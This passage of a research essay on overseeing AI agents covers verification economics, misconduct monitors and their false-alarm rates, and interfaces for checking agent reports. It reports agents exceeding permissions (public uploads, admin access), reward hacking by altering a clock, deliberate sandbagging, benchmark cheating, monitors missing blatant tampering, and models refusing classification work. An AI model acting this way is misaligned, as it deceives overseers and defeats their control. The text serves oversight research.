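| Prove a theorem | Every step | Whether it is the intended theorem |
| Write a compiler | Whether it builds Linux and passes other tests | Whether the tests cover enough |
| Copy 40,000 customer records | Whether every copy matches the original | Whether the agent may switch off the check |
| Order gloves for 600 clinics | Whether orders, deliveries and invoices agree | Whether the quantities make sense |
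| Summarise a night's work | Whether each quotation is in the transcript | Whether the summary leaves out something important |

Companies can move some questions from the last column to the middle one. If a company keeps a list of which agent may use which password, a program can compare every login with the list, and the assistant's opinion about permission no longer matters. Someone has to write and update the list, but that work grows with the number of rules, not the number of transcripts. No list can define "anything the customer would object to", so that question still needs human judgement.

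### When checking costs more than the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human capacity to check work, not intelligence, will limit economic growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly or not at all because it depends on human time. They think this explains why companies first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs, more work enters what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

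They expect companies to use agents there anyway, because a company keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. Suppose it costs $1 to have an agent settle an insurance claim, and the work is worth $50 to the insurer. One settlement in a thousand goes wrong and does $100,000 of harm, which averages $100 per claim. The insurer pays a fifth of that. A person could catch every such error for $40 a claim.

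| | Insurer's gain per claim | Gain per claim, counting all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $50 − $1 − $20 = $29 | $50 − $1 − $100 = −$51 |
| Human check | $50 − $1 − $40 = $9 | $50 − $1 − $40 = $9 |

The insurer does better without the check, although the unchecked work does more harm than good.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine parts, which agents are now taking over, and experts help train the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, and the research on correlated errors supports this.

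The argument is theoretical, and its assumption that human time limits verification is too pessimistic for some tasks. Human time limited the checking of Wiles's proof in 1993, but it hardly limits the checking of the Lean version. The assumption fits questions of motive and permission much better. Even with $400,000 of computing, the Hugging Face investigators had no time to check the agents' motives in detail.

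Two changes could each lead the insurer in the example to check claims. The first is to make it legally liable for all the harm. It would then lose $51 on each unchecked claim, so it would choose to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind. The second is to make checking cheaper, since the insurer would choose to check at any cost below $20 a claim. A tool that halved the time a person needs to check a claim would bring the cost down to $20, where the insurer would be indifferent, and a faster tool would make checking worthwhile.

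## Whether assistants can raise the alarm unasked

Making answers easier to check only helps with questions that someone has asked. To catch problems no one has thought to ask about, optimists would have an assistant read every transcript as it arrives and warn the overseer when something looks wrong.

Such monitors already exist. OpenAI uses models to read its own agents' reasoning and look for cheating and other misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they happen, without anyone having to ask, and gives three examples of actions it blocked inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent that needed read-only access to billing data tried to get full administrative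 control.

These are successes that the company chose to report. Whether an overseer can rely on such warnings depends on how many problems a monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises.

### How much misconduct monitors catch

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing monitors. It focuses on two kinds of misconduct. In reward hacking, an agent gets a good score by exploiting how the task is scored or ignoring its rules. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately does worse than it can, for instance to hide a dangerous skill.

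METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. They collected 103 cases of reward hacking, partly by looking into suspicious scores and searching for words such as "cheating". They found no naturally occurring severe sandbagging, so they told a model to underperform and had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the first model's reasoning.

The monitors scored each transcript from 0 to 10. Lowering the alarm cutoff catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless runs. METR reported results at a 5% false-positive rate because its researchers had time to review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

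Some of the misses were blatant. One agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

When Hall and Thompson reran these tests with newer models in October 2026, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging at the same false-positive rate. They concluded that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. Different instructions might have prevented the refusals, but Hall and Thompson stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A company would need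 to make sure its software doesn't record a refusal as "no alarm".

The sandbagging result is probably too favourable. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, while an agent that hid its abilities well might look like a weaker model. Monitors also detected sandbagging less well when METR hid the agent's reasoning from them, so the result depends on agents continuing to write down their reasoning.

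### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 100 of these involve serious misconduct. A monitor catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Each day it misses 20 bad runs and raises 80 real alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900), so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 106 people reviewing alarms for eight hours a day.

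In general, if a share *p* of runs are bad, and the monitor flags a share *r* of the bad runs and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is:

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same monitor looks much better on a test with more misconduct. At METR's rates, 103 cases of reward hacking and the 1,014 runs people had confirmed as harmless would produce about 90 real alarms and 51 false ones, so nearly two-thirds would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmark designers choose how common misuse is, and make it far more common than it is in practice. An F1 score from such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform in use.

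A stricter cutoff would reduce the false alarms. The table shows how much this would help if the monitor still caught 80 of the 100 bad runs, although in practice it would catch fewer.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

The lower false-positive rates may be out of reach. METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If a monitor gives the top score to 2% of harmless runs, any cutoff that raises alarms will raise about 2,000 false ones a day. It is also hard to show that a monitor's false-positive rate is very low. By the rule of three, a monitor that raised no false alarms on METR's 1,014 harmless runs could still flag up to 0.3% of harmless runs, or 300 a day.

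It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is measured per step or per run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that looked for agents about to leak information. The monitor's cutoff was meant to flag 5% of harmless steps, but it flagged at least one step in 59% of runs, so an overseer who stopped an agent at every flag would stop most runs.

The use Hall and Thompson recommend is also harder when misconduct is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one such project, which evaluated 8,600 real coding transcripts to find out how often agents misbehave. As with the earlier count of password misuse, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can distort the estimate. In the example of 100,000 runs, a company that believes the rate is 5% when it is really 5.1% will estimate 233 bad runs a day instead of 100.

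### What people do with too many alarms

Hospitals have decades of experience with unprompted warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may be harmful together, software displays an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of such alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

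People often attribute these rates to alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant warnings lead staff to ignore the relevant ones. But overriding an alert can be right, for example when the doctor already plans to monitor the patient. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 earlier reviews and found only one that included a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in how often people respond appropriately. Alerts can do good even when people override most of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research that links alerts and similar software to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors.

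Computer security is a closer comparison, because staff in security operations centres watch for rare misconduct in a mass of ordinary activity. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of their centre's alarms were false positives, but staff still had to look at them.

Most of these were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", in which the software correctly finds what it was set to detect but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The security team couldn't switch the alarm off because a real attack might use the same words. Agents will also produce many benign triggers, for instance by using a shared password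 with permission.

People can overlook a true alarm when there are many false ones. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new security tool had detected the attackers' malware, and security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff in Minneapolis may have been sceptical of it.

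Real attacks can be much rarer than the misconduct in the example of 100,000 runs. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million alerts that one centre recorded over four years. Only about 0.01% of the centre's daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

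The most direct evidence about agents comes from requests for permission. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, the kind of decline that Ray and colleagues recommend measuring. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. But real users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, which suggests that people pay attention when the decision is more substantial.

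### Ways to shorten the list

Companies have several ways to show people fewer alarms. Each of them gives software more say over what the overseer never sees.

Ranking alarms by severity directs attention to the top of the list. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital that sorted prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts led staff to intercept the prescription in 96.9% of cases, warnings in 54.2% and reminders in 0.99%. Some of this difference is desirable, because the lower levels covered less serious problems. But staff disregarded almost all of the 52,146 reminders, so a serious case among them had little chance of being noticed. Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the blind spots of analysts who skim by severity. An agent's misconduct can also rank low without any attempt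 to hide it, as the certificate helper's would if the monitor saw only the renewal.

Grouping similar alarms can save even more time. If 400 alarms concern agents that opened the same configuration file, and the company allows this, the overseer can dismiss them all at once. But if one of those agents also copied a password from the file and used it elsewhere, the overseer dismisses that misuse too. Looking at traces together can also reveal failures that no single trace shows, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*.

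A second AI could review the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 64 of the 80 real alarms and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. About 20% of the confirmed alarms would then be real, but the pair would miss 36 bad runs a day, compared with 20 for the first monitor alone. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor would confirm 72 real alarms and about 2,600 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

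Evidence on how well AI reviewers perform also conflicts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown its testers. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. The researchers varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage an action could do, whereas Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands. A monitor may therefore be good at recognising dangerous commands but poor at judging whether an agent has gone beyond an ambiguous instruction.

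With a fixed daily quota, the overseer sees only the most suspicious alarms, perhaps 50 a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports setting some limit, because it describes a demonstration in which giving tired reviewers too many actions to judge makes the system less safe. But a quota hides changes in the amount of misconduct. If the number of bad runs in a day rose from 100 to 500, the overseer would still see 50 alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a limit on the average rate of false alarms can also hide how unevenly they fall on different groups. If a tenth of the runs belong to a security team whose legitimate work resembles hacking, a monitor could flag 30% of that team's harmless runs and 2% of everyone else's, and still average about 5%.

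Software can also act on an alarm without telling anyone. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the software blocks an agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, it goes back to asking a person to approve each action. A false alarm therefore delays the agent slightly without taking any of the person's time. But the overseer may never hear about a real one. For example, if forty agents each tried to use a forbidden password in one night and gave up after one block, the company would be safe, but nobody would know about the attempts.

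The overseer can find some of the real alarms that a filter discards by reading a random sample of the discarded ones. Suppose the 50 alarms in the daily quota include 10 real ones. The other 5,025 alarms then contain the remaining 70. An overseer who reads ten of those at random each day will find about four real ones in a month, enough to show that the filter is discarding serious cases. The 20 bad runs a day that raise no alarm are much harder to find. Reading 300 unflagged runs at random over the same month would give only about a 6% chance of finding even one bad run.

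## Interfaces that let people check and contest an answer

An overseer who receives a warning or an answer still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose an assistant reports that 14 of last night's 1,000 agents used a password that nobody had given them. The interface can make that report easy or hard to check.

A good interface would link each claim to the passage it is based on. It would show the steps the assistant took to reach the figure of 14 and let the overseer rerun them. It would also show what the answer doesn't cover, such as the 800 of the 1,000 transcripts that the assistant didn't read. And it would let other people, such as the engineer who set up the agents, dispute a case and see how the result changes.

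### Analysis Plans

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a way to make the steps of an analysis visible. Docent's users often have a coding agent such as Claude Code do the analysis. The agent may misread the data, make an assumption nobody agreed to, or select examples that support its conclusion, and none of this shows in the finished report. The important choices are also hard to find in the full log, which runs to hundreds of lines. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) raises a similar concern about charts, citing studies in which AI models made consequential design choices that users didn't notice.

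With an Analysis Plan, the coding agent writes its intended analysis as a short program, which Docent displays as a sequence of steps. Query steps select, count and group records. In reading steps, a model judges what a query has selected and cites the passages it relied on. Notes explain the plan, for example by describing the behaviour a definition is meant to capture. A reading step can wait for approval, so a person can first see the model's exact instructions and which transcripts it will read.

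Transluce demonstrated this on SWE-rebench, which tests whether agents can complete recent changes to real software projects. It wanted to check whether some of the successful agents had cheated, since agents are known to write code that fits only the tests or to copy a solution left in their environment. Claude Code turned the question into a two-step plan. A query first selected 200 runs that the benchmark had scored as solved, and GPT-5.5 then read each run with a definition of suspicious behaviour. Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

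A reviewer can learn a lot from such a short plan. The query left out failed runs, so the result can't show how often agents cheat and still fail. It took the first 200 runs sorted by identifier. Docent generates identifiers at random, so this is in effect a random sample that anyone can draw again. The reviewer can also question the definition. For example, programmers routinely list a project's past changes, but doing so can reveal the official fix. A model may not flag this if the definition doesn't mention it.

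People will notice some gaps only if they know to check for them. According to Transluce's documentation, the model receives the messages in a transcript but none of the data stored alongside them unless the plan includes it. If a company keeps its list of permissions in that data and the plan leaves it out, the model will judge whether an agent had permission without the list. A plan can also limit the model to the last five messages of each transcript. A query returns at most 10,000 rows, so a single query about 12,000 agents would miss at least 2,000 of them.

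The review is also optional. Users can have every reading step approved automatically, and in one of its sample requests, Transluce tells the coding agent to accept the plan and go straight to the report. Since users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, many would probably approve plans without reading them.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Well before companies ran large teams of agents, researchers were testing whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers. Much of this work is about overreliance, or accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

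In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so nobody could do especially well just by following its answers. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

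On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The exception was book reviews, where explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.

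Bansal and colleagues also tested a small version of the opposing account, in which the AI highlighted the best evidence for the other answer as well as for its own when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. This is a little discouraging for overseers who hope to correct a slanted summary by asking for the other side.

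*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for such results, arguing that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only insofar as it lets them verify the answer. If an AI draws a route out of a maze, a person can quickly check that the route works. But if an AI highlights the words that led it to call a review fake, the person learns something about the AI and still can't tell whether the review is fake.

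They sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 24, it didn't. In 21 of those, people working with the AI failed to beat both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did beat both, but so did people who got the AI's advice without an explanation. In all five comparisons where the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together did better than either alone.

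The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were public, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. They also limit their argument to single decisions and exclude audits of an AI's general behavior. The argument therefore applies to an overseer who must accept or reject one claim about a password, but not necessarily to one who wants to understand the whole system.

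### Making checks cheaper, or forcing people to think

The maze example comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 people work on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In the first of five studies, some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Seeing the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

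The same route written as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, probably because it was tedious to follow. In another version, the route turned blue after passing through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

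Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. A link that opens a transcript at the exact line keeps that effort low, much as the drawn route did, while a link to the start of a million-token transcript is closer to the list of directions. However, an overseer has no visible clue when an assistant leaves something out, whereas every wrong suggestion in the experiment came with a route that went through a wall, so the mistake was always on the screen.

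Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people had to choose before they saw its advice and could then revise their choice, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these three groups and shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

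| | No AI | Advice with a plain explanation | Advice with a design that makes people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs reduced overreliance, but on questions where the AI was wrong, people still did much better without AI, which isn't an option for someone overseeing a thousand agents. The designs also didn't clearly improve overall performance, and people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study supports interrupting people in some way but doesn't show that having them decide first works better than the other designs.

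### Studies with language models and agents

Those tasks took a person seconds or minutes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, people used an existing interface that lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it long-winded and missed small but important errors. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

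The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, fewer with one based on citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

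Analysis Plans could create the same false confidence, because they too show a process. The model can misjudge a transcript even when the query and instructions are sensible, so the overseer still has to open some of the transcripts.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. People using the interface trusted the language model less, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less in their writing. This may be because learning the new interface took attention away from the task, or because the interface's openness made people trust the system as a whole. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes a study in which long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and leave them unable to judge how well they had done. It also points out that most oversight tools are designed for users with the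 time and motivation for a proper inspection. Users may lack these in practice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents mainly as spot checks and rules of thumb.

### What a link to the evidence cannot prove

A working link can lead to a passage that is false. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, one person had the agent order food from a restaurant's website. The log recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two. An assistant could have reported "three items ordered" with an accurate citation to that log. To catch the error, someone would have had to check the cart or a separate record of it.

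A link also doesn't show that a passage is typical. Suppose an assistant examining a system of a thousand agents writes that "agents repeatedly reused old passwords" and links to five transcripts. The overseer can open all five and confirm that each agent did so, but can't tell from them whether five agents did it or three hundred. To judge that, the overseer needs to know how many transcripts the assistant read and how many it flagged.

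Links are least useful for omissions, which have no passage to cite, and for claims that something never happened, which no single passage can prove.

An interface can still provide some of the missing information. A reading step in Docent produces a table with one row for each item the model judged, including those it found harmless, so the overseer can count the flagged transcripts and open a random few of the others. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that reviewers need to see what an agent looked for and didn't find, and which sources it never opened. For the password question, the assistant could put this above its answer: "Of 1,000 transcripts, the query selected 200. I read all 200 in full and none of the other 800. In tests, I caught nine in ten known cases." This may be more useful than a longer explanation, since Bansal and colleagues found that people did as well with a confidence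 score alone as with a score and an explanation.

### Disputing a finding

Research on contestable AI is mostly about people affected by a decision, such as an applicant who is refused a loan. Besides reasons, they need a way to object and a person with the power to change the decision. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest certain decisions that software makes without human involvement. A customer whose order an agent has cancelled may need a similar right, but usually can't see the agent's transcript, so the company would have to supply the relevant part.

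The overseer and the company's engineers can see the records, so they can also test an objection. Suppose nine of the 14 agents took their passwords from a shared configuration file, and an engineer argues that the passwords were there for agents to use. According to Transluce's documentation for Docent, the on-screen plan is read-only, so the engineer asks the coding agent to change the definition of misuse and run the plan again. Docent reuses the stored results of any unchanged step. If the nine cases disappear and the other five remain, the dispute was about what counts as permission, which someone with the authority can settle. If one of the five also disappears, the engineer should open that transcript.

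A result may also change by chance. If the model changes its verdict on 2% of transcripts each time it rereads them, about four of the 200 verdicts will change regardless of the new definition. Running the original plan again won't reveal this, because Docent returns the stored results. The engineer could have the model reread the transcripts under the old definition, with a trivial change of wording so that Docent doesn't reuse the earlier verdicts. The number of verdicts that change would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

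An engineer who is responsible for the agents also has a reason to keep adjusting the definition until it no longer covers the cases. The company should keep every version of the plan, with its results and the reason for each change, and have someone outside the project choose between them. That person could label 20 of the disputed transcripts before seeing either set of verdicts, then check which definition's verdicts match the labels better.
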